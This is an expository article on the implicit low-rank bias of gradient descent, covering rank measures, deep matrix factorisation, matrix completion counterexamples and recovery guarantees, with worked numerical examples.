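# The low-rank bias of overparameterised training and its use in generalisation bounds

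## What low rank means and where it can appear in a trained model

Low-rank bias is the tendency of neural-network training to find weight matrices that have low rank, or nearly so. A low-rank matrix sends every input into a subspace with few dimensions. Most of a network's parameters are in matrices, one or more per layer, which training adjusts step by step until the network's predictions match a set of examples. In a large network, many different matrices match the examples equally well, but the ones that training finds often have low or nearly low rank. Such a network is simpler than its parameter count suggests, and this simplicity can help prove guarantees about its performance on new data. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also connects low-rank bias to several efficient methods for training and fine-tuning large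 models.

### Many solutions, one training run

A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training data in many different ways, and it interpolates the data when it fits them exactly. A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are. An exact fit to the training data does not guarantee a low loss on new data, so theorists track the generalisation gap, which is the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap, and a dimension-free bound does not grow with the input dimension or the number of parameters.

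In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how large the gap between training and test accuracy can become in a network that normally does well. They trained a small version of the image classifier Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without data augmentation or weight decay (an explicit penalty on the squared size of the parameters), it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones and kept the same optimiser settings, the network again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level for ten classes. The architecture, parameter count and training algorithm were the same in both runs, so none of these can by itself explain the small gap in the first.

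Training may reach good solutions rather than bad ones because of the path it takes. Gradient descent starts from initial parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is its limit as the step size goes to zero, and follows the smooth path dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. The implicit bias of a training algorithm is its tendency to reach some solutions that fit the training data rather than others, even though no term in the loss favours them.

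Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, conjecture that this bias lets overparameterised networks generalise, although their worked examples of it all concern linear functions. Min, MacDonald and Vidal, in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias, and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, review later work that describes it as a bias towards simplicity. Low rank is one way to make "simplicity" precise, as are small norm, sparsity and wide classification margins.

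### A solution that stays in the span of the data

Even linear regression has an implicit bias, which can be seen with a single training example. Suppose a model has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and one training input, x = (3, 4), with target 10. The model predicts w·x = 3w₁ + 4w₂, so it fits the example exactly whenever w is on the line 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10. The points (1.2, 1.6), (2, 1) and (−2, 4) are all on this line, but for the new input (4, −3) they give very different predictions of 0, 5 and −20.

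With the loss ½(w·x − 10)², the gradient is (w·x − 10)x, the prediction error times the input. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of x = (3, 4) to the weights. If the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.02, the first error is −10, so the first step adds 0.02 × 10 × (3, 4) and moves the weights to (0.6, 0.8), where the prediction is 5. The second step moves them to (0.9, 1.2), with prediction 7.5, and the third to (1.05, 1.4), with prediction 8.75. The error halves each time and the weights approach (1.2, 1.6). Gradient flow follows the same straight line to the same point. The solution (1.2, 1.6) is the shortest of all solutions, with length 2, compared with about 2.24 for (2, 1).

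The endpoint depends on the starting point. From (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the input, the same procedure ends at (5.2, −1.4), because no step changes the component perpendicular to the input.

The same argument works for n examples and d weights, with n smaller than d. Put the inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y. Balzano and colleagues sum the training steps and find that the weights at any point equal the starting weights plus Xᵀz, for some list z of n numbers. If training starts from zero, the weights therefore stay in the span of the inputs (the set of all their weighted sums), which has at most n dimensions. If the inputs are linearly independent and the steps are small enough, training converges to w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. In the example, XXᵀ is 25, so w = (3, 4) × 10/25 = (1.2, 1.6).

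This is a weak account of low rank. It limits the dimension only to the number of examples, so a linear model with a million features and 50,000 examples may still use 50,000 directions, and once the examples outnumber the features the limit excludes nothing. The interesting claims concern a rank far below the number of examples. The argument also does not use the targets, so it holds equally for random labels, where there is nothing to learn. Finally, the solution here is a single column of numbers, so rank minimisation does not apply to it, as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) notes.

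The size of the minimum norm also does not predict test error. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm fit to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images before fitting, the error fell to 0.6% but the norm rose to 390.

### Ways to count directions

To study ranks far below the number of examples, we need to count the directions that a matrix uses. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, measure how much it scales each of its principal directions. For a diagonal matrix with non-negative entries, they are the diagonal entries in decreasing order. For example, the 4 × 4 matrix diag(9, 4, 1, 0), which has these numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, scales three directions by 9, 4 and 1 and maps the fourth to zero.

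The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, here 3, and equals the dimension of the subspace that the matrix maps into. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, point out that a tiny change to a matrix can change its rank. For example, replacing the 0 with 0.001 raises the rank to 4. Training rarely produces singular values that are exactly zero, so most empirical work uses continuous substitutes for rank.

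The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared singular values) divided by the square of the largest singular value. For the example, whose singular values are 9, 4 and 1, it is (81 + 16 + 1)/81, or about 1.21. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a different stand-in for the rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares pₖ, here 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14. The effective rank is e raised to the entropy of these shares, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. The entropy here is about 0.83, so the effective rank is about 2.29. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

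The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so a matrix with singular values 9, 4 and 1 has nuclear norm 14. The Schatten-p quasi-norm generalises this by raising each singular value to the power p, adding the results, and raising the sum to the power 1/p. The nuclear norm is the case p = 1. For p below 1 the triangle inequality fails, which is why it is called a quasi-norm. With p = ½, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the quasi-norm is 6² = 36. As p approaches 0, the sum of the powers approaches the rank, which is 3 here. The sum is 3.39 at p = 0.1 and 3.04 at p = 0.01.

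| Measure | diag(9, 4, 1, 0) | diag(9, 4, 1, 0.001) | diag(3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1.21 | 1.21 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 2.29 | 2.30 | 4 |
| Nuclear norm | 14 | 14.001 | 14 |
| Schatten-½ quasi-norm | 36 | 36.38 | 56 |

The first and last matrices have the same nuclear norm, although the last uses all four directions equally. Doubling a matrix also doubles its nuclear norm but leaves all three ranks unchanged. A small nuclear norm is therefore not the same as low rank. The nuclear norm is computationally convenient because it is the tightest convex approximation of the rank, so standard optimisation methods can minimise it.

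The stable and effective ranks can also drift far apart. If each singular value is half the one before, a matrix of size n has rank n, yet Ipsen and Saibaba show that its stable rank never exceeds 4/3. Its effective rank approaches 4 as n grows. The stable rank is especially sensitive to a single large singular value. For diag(10, 1, 1, 1) it is 1.03, and deleting the row and column that hold the 10 raises it to 3, something that cannot happen with the ordinary rank. So a low stable rank may mean that one direction dominates, while many others remain in use. (Names are a hazard here. Some authors call the stable rank "effective rank" or "numerical rank", so it is worth checking which formula a paper uses.)

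### Five places to look

Researchers report low rank in a model's weights, weight updates, gradients, activations and outputs. A result about one of these often does not carry over to another.

Let W₀ be a layer's weight matrix before training and W the matrix afterwards. The update is W − W₀. Initial weights are usually random and of full rank, so an update of rank 5 leaves a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a rank of at least 995. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, study low rank in the updates: they find that training changes the weights mostly inside a fixed subspace, whose dimension depends on the number of outputs and not on the width of the layer. Fine-tuning methods can also impose a low-rank update. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W₀ and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix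 and rank 8, that means 12,288 trainable numbers in place of 589,824. A related quantity, the intrinsic dimension, is the smallest number of random directions in parameter space in which training still reaches a set share of full performance. It describes the training of the whole network and not any one matrix. (Ipsen and Saibaba use the same name for something else, the trace of a matrix divided by its largest singular value.)

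The gradients used in individual training steps can be approximately low-rank. *Gradient-Free Optimization for Matrix functions* (2026) counts a gradient matrix as such if its best rank-r approximation has an error of at most a small fraction δ of the matrix's norm. With r = 4 and δ = 5%, 83% of the query matrices, 59% of the key matrices and 58% of the value matrices met this criterion across 1,024 attention heads, the components of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a text. But low-rank gradients do not guarantee a low-rank total update. Four rank-one steps, each along a different coordinate axis, add up to an update of rank 4. The total stays low-rank only if successive gradients stay in roughly the same subspace. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025), which identifies a dominant rank-two part in the gradients of two-layer networks, accordingly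 treats convergence to low-rank weights as a separate question.

Activations are the numbers that a layer passes on. The activations for many inputs form a matrix, with one column per input, and its rank can differ from that of the weight matrix. In a linear network, a low-rank weight matrix forces low-rank activations, but the nonlinear functions between layers can raise the rank. For example, ReLU, the most familiar of these functions, replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns the rank-1 matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into the rank-2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Full-rank weights can also produce low-rank activations if the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

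A classifier or language model outputs logits, the scores it assigns to each possible answer before turning them into probabilities. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) examines the matrix of average logits per class in a simplified deep network whose input features are free parameters. With ten classes and three layers, training often ended at a low-rank matrix, even though a known alternative separates the classes by a larger normalised margin. In a related simulation with 16 classes, the effective rank after long training fell steadily as the number of layers grew.

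### Four possible causes

A measurement of low rank does not identify its cause, and there are at least four candidates.

Low rank is due to the optimiser when it results from the path training takes, as the short solution did in the regression example when training started from zero. In that case, a different starting point or algorithm can remove the low rank. Theorists test this idea mainly on matrix factorisation, which means learning a matrix as a product of two or more trainable matrices. This is the same as training a linear network.

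An explicit penalty, by contrast, changes which solutions are best. For a product of two matrices, Balzano and colleagues show that weight decay on the factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. If the target is diag(9, 4, 1, 0) and the penalty has strength 2, the best product is diag(7, 2, 0, 0), which has rank 2, whatever algorithm finds it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also acts on average like a penalty on the squared nuclear norm in a two-layer linear network.

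Low rank can also come from the data. If the relation between inputs and targets has rank 3, a linear model that captures it exactly also has rank 3, regardless of the optimiser. Bartlett and colleagues similarly warn that, in the harmless overfitting they analyse in linear regression, part of the regularisation comes from how fast the variance of the data falls off across directions. They distinguish this from the implicit regularisation due to gradient descent.

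A network's architecture limits the rank of its weights and outputs. The last weight matrix of a ten-class classifier has ten rows, so its rank cannot exceed ten. If a language model has a linear output layer, the rank of its logits cannot exceed the width of the layer before it. Depth may also favour low rank. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) summarises a conjecture by Huh and colleagues that the volume of functions with low-effective-rank embeddings (internal representations of the inputs) grows with depth. If that is right, deep networks with randomly drawn weights should tend to have such embeddings even before training.

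Low rank can have several causes within one result. A theorem by Balzano and colleagues on deep linear networks assumes that the target has rank r, which is a property of the data, and that gradient descent begins from a particular kind of starting point. Training then changes at most 2r singular directions of each weight matrix. The remaining singular values stay equal to one another, and in deep networks without weight decay they stay close to their initial size. The update therefore has low rank, but the weights themselves come close to low rank only if the remaining singular values start small or weight decay shrinks them.

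## Proofs for linear networks and matrix factorisation

A linear network computes a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices. Splitting a matrix into factors doesn't expand what the model can represent, but it changes which solution gradient descent reaches, and theorists can often track each singular value during training. The strongest proofs that an optimiser can cause low rank therefore concern linear networks. They cover gradient flow and plain gradient descent, but not optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

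### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

Matrix sensing is the task of recovering an unknown n × n matrix X* from m measurements. Measurement i uses a known matrix Aᵢ and returns yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X*⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. In the special case of matrix completion, each measurement returns one entry of X*, and the rest must be filled in. The known entries serve as training data and the missing ones as test data. When m is far below n², infinitely many matrices fit the measurements exactly.

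Most of the proofs concern symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, for which the eigenvalues and singular values are the same. Any such matrix equals UUᵀ for some matrix U. If U is n × n, this factorisation does not limit the rank, so any low rank must have another cause.

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) generated symmetric 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 and took 300 random measurements of each, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries in a symmetric matrix of this size. They wrote the unknown matrix as UUᵀ, with U also 50 × 50, and ran gradient descent on U with small steps from a start near zero. The solutions came close to the original matrix, and their nuclear norm was close to the smallest of any matrix that fits the measurements. The nuclear norm was still close to the minimum with only 25 measurements, which are too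 few to recover the original matrix.

They saw a similar pattern in a set of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Gradient descent on the matrix itself gave a nuclear norm of 20,912 and a test error of 1.000, while gradient descent on two factors gave a nuclear norm of 8,876 and a test error of 0.2631. The solution with the smallest possible nuclear norm, 8,391, had a test error of 0.2880, slightly higher than that of the two-factor solution.

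### The nuclear norm conjecture

From these experiments, Gunasekar and colleagues drew a general conjecture about gradient flow started from αX₀, where X₀ is any full-rank matrix and α is positive. They conjectured that if the flow's endpoint approaches a limit as α tends to zero, and this limit fits the measurements, then it has the smallest nuclear norm of all fitting matrices.

They proved it for initialisations of the form αI, where I is the identity matrix, when the measurement matrices commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair). Commuting symmetric matrices share a basis of eigenvectors, and the whole problem is diagonal in that basis.

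An example with one measurement illustrates the mechanism. Let A = diag(2, 1) and y = 4, so that diag(x₁, x₂) fits whenever 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. Under gradient flow on U, each entry grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to the corresponding entry of A. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = α, this gives x₁ = αe⁴ˢ and x₂ = αe²ˢ, where s is the prediction shortfall integrated over time, so x₂ = √(αx₁). With α = 10⁻⁶, the flow stops at about x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.0014. This matrix is almost rank 1, and its nuclear norm is close to 2, the smallest possible for a matrix that fits. Gradient flow on the matrix itself, starting from zero, moves in the direction of A and stops at diag(1.6, 0.8), which has rank 2 and nuclear norm 2.4.

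The proof does not extend to measurements that do not commute, because the order of the small steps then matters and combinations of steps can move the matrix in directions that no single measurement provides. For this case, Gunasekar and colleagues relied on simulations, including a search through 3 × 3 completion problems with four known entries, each set to one of ten values. With small initialisation, most solutions had nearly minimal nuclear norm.

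Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the proof for commuting measurements to products of three or more factors, and again found that training reaches the solution with minimum nuclear norm. But in their experiments, deeper factorisations gave different solutions with lower rank.

Arora and colleagues ruled out the obvious repair, which is to replace the nuclear norm with a Schatten-p quasi-norm whose p shrinks with depth. (Weight decay on the factors does lead to such quasi-norms, but it is an explicit penalty.) Their counterexample is a commuting problem in which the flow ends at diag(1, 1, 0, …, 0). Adding ε to the two off-diagonal entries of the upper 2 × 2 block preserves the fit to the measurements and changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Their sum stays at 2, but the sum of their p-th powers falls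 for every p below 1. For p = ½ and ε = ½, it falls from 2 to 1.93. The flow has therefore not minimised any of these quasi-norms, even locally.

### One singular value at a time

Studying the path of training has been more successful than looking for a quantity that the endpoint minimises. In the simplest case, every entry of the target is known. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) use this case as a warm-up in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*.

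Let W = UUᵀ be the learned matrix and W* the target, and let the loss be ¼‖W − W*‖², with the Frobenius norm. Gradient flow on the factor is then

dU/dt = (W* − W)U,

and the product rule gives

dW/dt = (W* − W)W + W(W* − W).

Suppose W starts at αI. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of W*, both matrices are diagonal, and the equation keeps W diagonal. Each diagonal entry σ then evolves on its own towards the matching eigenvalue μ of the target:

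dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ).

While σ is tiny, μ − σ is almost μ, so σ grows like αe^(2μt). It reaches an appreciable size at about t = log(1/α)/(2μ) and then levels off as it approaches μ. The exact solution is σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt)).

Suppose α = 10⁻⁶ and the target has eigenvalues 4 and 1. Since log(10⁶) ≈ 13.8, the jumps come near t = 13.8/8 ≈ 1.7 and t = 13.8/2 = 6.9.

| Time | Entry with target 4 | Entry with target 1 |
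|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.000007 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.0004 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

If training stops at t = 3, the learned matrix is almost exactly diag(4, 0), the best rank-1 approximation of the target. If it continues to t = 10, the matrix has rank 2. Reducing the initialisation scale to α = 10⁻¹² doubles both waiting times, which lengthens the period when the matrix is close to rank 1.

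This process is called sequential or incremental learning. When every entry is known, only the target fits, so sequential learning does not by itself make the final solution low-rank. When entries are missing, a low-rank matrix may fit all the data before the later singular values have grown. Training then stops at that low-rank solution.

This process is also called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction still lowers the loss, and here each truncated version of the target, such as diag(4, 0), is a saddle. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) includes a theorem of this kind for two-layer linear networks. The time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of the inverse initial scale, while the time taken to move to the next saddle does not grow as the initial scale shrinks. The loss curve therefore alternates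 between long plateaus and sharp drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of such behaviour for linear networks, and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, but calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem.

In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) analysed gradient descent with finite steps instead of gradient flow, for products of any number of factors. They calculated the intervals in which the learned matrix stays close to a low-rank approximation of the target. In one test, the target was a 200 × 200 matrix with non-zero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. The nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, which they call effective rank, fell to 1 and then rose in steps, with plateaus where the theory predicted them (the three levels for this target are 1, 1.5 and 1.6). *Stability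 of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that these low-rank intervals are stable under perturbations of the target matrix.

The form of the initialisation can matter as well as its size. Chou and colleagues prove that when every factor starts at the same multiple of the identity, training recovers only the positive eigenvalues of a symmetric target and sends the negative ones to zero. If one factor instead starts at a slightly smaller multiple, training recovers all the eigenvalues.

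### Deeper products widen the gaps

Arora and colleagues derived a growth law for the singular values of a product of N matrices, with any smooth enough loss ℓ (analytic, in technical terms):

dσ/dt = N · σ^(2−2/N) · g, where g = −⟨∇ℓ(W), uvᵀ⟩.

Here u and v are the singular vectors for σ, and g is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ increased. With N = 1 there is no factorisation, and σ grows at rate g. With N = 2 it grows at rate 2σg, which gives the equation of the previous section when g = μ − σ.

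A singular value's growth rate depends more strongly on its current size in deeper networks. Suppose two singular values are 0.1 and 0.01 and have equal gradient components. At depth 1 they grow equally fast. At depth 2 the larger grows 10 times as fast, at depth 3 about 21.5 times, and at depth 4 about 31.6 times. The ratio of their growth rates approaches 100 as depth increases.

In the earlier problem, with 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 and a start at 10⁻⁶, a product of two factors left x₂ at 0.0014, while a product of three leaves it at about 0.000008. At depth 3, x₂ could never grow beyond eight times its initial size, however large x₁ became. Arora and colleagues show more generally that, with a single measurement and depth 3 or more, once the singular vectors have settled, a lagging singular value levels off while the leading one keeps growing.

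The growth law assumes that the initial weights are balanced, meaning that neighbouring factors satisfy Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ. Their singular values then match, and the output directions of one layer align with the input directions of the next. Initial weights very close to zero approximately satisfy this condition. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect balance in standard networks with practical initial weights.

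To test the effect of depth, Arora and colleagues completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. All factors were full-size, and the learning rate and the standard deviation of the initial weights were each 0.001. When they revealed many entries, factorisations of depth 2, 3 and 4 all recovered the matrix. When they revealed few entries, depths 3 and 4 were clearly more accurate than depth 2 and hardly differed from each other.

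They then compared these solutions with the minimum nuclear norm solution. The two coincided when many entries were known, but when few were known, gradient descent found matrices with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm, and the difference was greater at depth 3 than at depth 2. The experiments with few known entries are the informative ones because, given enough data, the matrix of lowest rank also has the smallest nuclear norm, so recovering it doesn't show whether gradient descent favours low rank or a small nuclear norm.

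### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu replaced the nuclear norm with an algorithm, which they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It minimises a convex loss f over symmetric matrices W = UUᵀ with no negative eigenvalues, and adds one dimension at a time:

1. Start at W = 0, with no columns in U.
2. Compute −∇f(W), the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and find its top eigenvector u.
3. Add the column √ε·u to U, where ε is tiny. This raises the maximum rank by one.
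4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until the gradient vanishes.
5. Stop if −∇f(W) has no positive eigenvalue, because W is then a global minimum. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Gradient flow on a full-size U behaves almost the same way if it starts close enough to zero. While W is tiny, −∇f(W) is almost a constant matrix Q, so dU/dt ≈ QU. The part of U along each eigenvector of Q then grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. By the time U is no longer small, the top eigenvector dominates and W is close to rank 1. The flow continues along a nearly rank-1 path until the gradient almost vanishes. If W does not yet fit the data, the flow is then near a saddle, and the direction that grows fastest again dominates as it leaves.

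The proof for the first phase requires the top eigenvalue of −∇f(0) to be positive and strictly larger than the second. The starting matrix must also have a component along the top eigenvector that does not vanish relative to the matrix's size. If f is also analytic and the rank-1 path stays bounded, that path has an endpoint. If the endpoint is a global minimum, gradient flow converges to it as the starting size goes to zero.

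The later phases are less well established because their theorem assumes that the flow arrives near each saddle with a large enough component along the next top eigenvector. Li, Luo and Lyu expect this to be true in typical problems but leave the justification to future work. In simulations with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and 30% of its entries known, gradient descent followed the path of the greedy algorithm more closely when the initial weights were smaller.

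The theorem for the first phase is enough to refute the nuclear norm conjecture. Li, Luo and Lyu construct a 4 × 4 completion problem with six known entries, three of them equal to their mirror images. In general the large entries have a value R above 1. With R = 100, the problem and two of its solutions are:

| Row | Known entries | Smallest nuclear norm | Limit of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
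| 1 | ?, ?, 1, 100 | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 1, 100, 1, 100 |
| 2 | ?, ?, 100, ? | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 100, 10,000, 100, 10,000 |
| 3 | 1, 100, ?, ? | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 1, 100, 1, 100 |
| 4 | 100, ?, ?, ? | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 100, 10,000, 100, 10,000 |

The solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400. Gradient flow from infinitesimal initialisation reaches the rank-1 solution, whose nuclear norm is 20,002.

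This counterexample depends on the initialisation being infinitesimal. At W = 0, the two largest eigenvalues of −∇f are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the leading direction outgrows the next one very slowly. For it to be ten times as large by the end of the exponential phase, the initial size would have to be around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the final one. With R = 2, the eigenvalues are about 2.56 and 1.56, and an initial size of around 0.003 is enough. The minimum nuclear norm is then 8, while the rank-1 solution has nuclear norm 10, which still contradicts the conjecture.

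Greater depth relaxes this requirement. In a two-factor product, the part of W outside the leading direction shrinks roughly like α^(1−μ₂/μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues, so reducing α barely helps when they are close. For three or more factors that start at multiples of the identity, Li, Luo and Lyu prove, under further regularity conditions, that the distance to the rank-1 solution shrinks in proportion to α. Using more than three factors does not improve this order, which is consistent with the near-identical results of Arora and colleagues at depths 3 and 4.

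### A problem in which every norm diverges

The 4 × 4 example rules out only the nuclear norm as the quantity gradient descent minimises. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) rules out all norms and quasi-norms with a single 2 × 2 matrix. Its top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, its bottom-right entry is 0, and its top-left entry, w, is missing.

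Every exact solution has determinant w·0 − 1·1 = −1 and therefore rank 2, but solutions with a large w are almost rank 1. With w = 0, both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is 2. With w = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, and the effective rank is about 1.001. Minimising a norm keeps w moderate, whereas minimising the effective rank pushes w towards plus or minus infinity.

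When gradient flow trains a product of two or more matrices from a balanced start, the determinant of the product keeps its sign, because a singular value that approaches zero also slows down and never crosses zero. If the determinant starts positive, it therefore stays positive, even though every exact solution has a negative determinant. As the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, this requires w multiplied by the bottom-right entry to stay above roughly 1. So w must exceed about 100 when the bottom-right entry is 0.01, and about 10,000 when it is 0.0001.

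Razin and Cohen prove that if the determinant of the product matrix is positive at initialisation, every norm and quasi-norm grows at least in proportion to 1/√loss, while the effective rank approaches 1. This condition holds with probability one half under common random initialisations. The theorem also assumes that the loss reaches zero. They prove this only for two factors whose product starts at a multiple of the identity, and observe it in simulations at other depths.

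The example is the limit of problems that have finite rank-1 solutions. For instance, if the bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, setting w = 100 gives an exact rank-1 solution. Razin and Cohen show that the norms grow less as that entry moves further from zero.

The 4 × 4 example contradicts the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues. The infinite case does not strictly contradict it, because the conjecture assumes that the flow has a finite limit. In a later thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), Razin extends the argument to tensors, arrays with more than two dimensions.

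Both examples also show that low rank does not guarantee good predictions. In the 4 × 4 problem, gradient flow fills in some missing entries with 10,000, although no known entry exceeds 100. These values are correct if the true matrix has rank 1, but far too large if all its entries are of moderate size.

### Linear classifiers

*Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) studies single-output deep linear networks trained to classify two linearly separable classes. With the logistic loss, increasing the margins of correctly classified examples always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit instead of converging as they do in matrix completion.

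Ji and Telgarsky prove that each weight matrix, divided by its Frobenius norm, approaches a rank-1 matrix. Neighbouring layers also align, so that each layer's single output direction becomes the only direction to which the next layer responds. Under a further condition on the data, the whole network approaches the maximum margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

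The proof relies on gradient flow conserving the difference Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ for each pair of neighbouring layers. The last layer has a single row, so its rank is 1. For the layer before it, WₖWₖᵀ must therefore equal a rank-1 matrix plus a constant matrix fixed at initialisation. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer, down to the first.

In every layer, the squared singular values other than the largest add up to at most a constant D, which depends only on the initial weights. If D is 4 and a layer's squared Frobenius norm has grown to 100, the largest squared singular value is at least 96, and the stable rank is at most 100/96, or about 1.04. If the initial weights are balanced, D is zero and every layer has rank 1 from the start.

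This theorem is about the weights, since a function with one output has rank 1 whatever the training algorithm. The single output limits the last layer to rank 1, and gradient descent drives the earlier layers towards rank 1 as well. The final classifier is the same as for a single layer, whatever the depth. Arora and colleagues identify the number of outputs as the main difference from their own setting, where depth changes the solution.

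### Guarantees of recovery

The counterexamples use few measurements, chosen to separate low rank from small norms. With enough random measurements, factorised gradient descent provably finds the true low-rank matrix. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property: for every matrix X of rank at most r,

(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and δ is a small constant. In other words, the measurements almost preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so none of them can hide.

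Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved that gradient descent on a d × d factor U, started from a small initialisation, recovers a d × d matrix of rank r from about d·r² random measurements, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to α√d, where α is the initialisation scale, so it goes to zero with α even though U has d² parameters. As long as the learned matrix is nearly low-rank, the restricted isometry property ensures that the training loss behaves like the expected loss on new measurements. Gradient descent on that expected loss, from a small initialisation, in turn keeps the matrix nearly low-rank.

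This argument depends on the factorisation. The gradient with respect to the matrix contains errors in many directions because there are few measurements. In the factorised model, each step multiplies these errors by the current U, which is still small in most directions. Li, Ma and Zhang report that gradient descent on the matrix itself generalised less well in simulations, even from a small initialisation.

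*Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2021) allows random initial weights and any number of columns in U above the true rank. It divides training into three phases. In the first, gradient descent acts like the power method, which multiplies a vector repeatedly by the same matrix until the leading eigenvectors dominate. In the second, the remaining relevant directions grow until training has moved past the saddle points. In the third, the matrix converges to the target, up to an error that depends on α. Extra columns shorten the first phase because a wider random start is already better aligned with the relevant directions.

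When U has at least twice as many columns as the true rank, the bound on the final error is proportional to α^(21/16), where α is the scale of the initialisation. Making α 10 times smaller therefore reduces the bound about 20-fold, while the number of steps grows only with log(1/α).

However, the theorem requires a very small initialisation. If the target's largest non-zero eigenvalue is four times the smallest, as in the example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, one factor in the upper limit on α is 8⁻²⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻²², even with a full-size U. This limit is a sufficient condition, so much larger initialisations may work in practice.

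Matrix completion does not satisfy the restricted isometry property, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved has rank 1 but every measurement of it is zero. The guarantees that assume this property therefore do not cover the completion experiments. They also cannot be used to determine whether gradient descent is biased towards low rank or small nuclear norm, because under their assumptions the true matrix minimises both among the matrices that fit the measurements.

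### What a larger start changes

In most of these results, the bias towards low rank weakens as the initial weights grow. With α = 1 instead of 10⁻⁶, training on the problem with 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 ends at about diag(1.41, 1.19). Both diagonal entries are well above zero, and the nuclear norm of 2.59 is higher than the 2.4 reached without factorisation. Gunasekar and colleagues found a similar pattern in small completion problems, where solutions were near the minimum nuclear norm when the norm of the initial U was 0.00001 or 0.001, but often not when it was 1.

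With a larger initialisation, the stages of sequential learning overlap. For the target with eigenvalues 4 and 1, starting at α = 0.1 brings the two predicted jumps forward to times of about 0.3 and 1.2. The larger entry is then at most about 11 times the smaller one, whereas starting at α = 10⁻⁶ makes it tens of thousands of times larger at one point.

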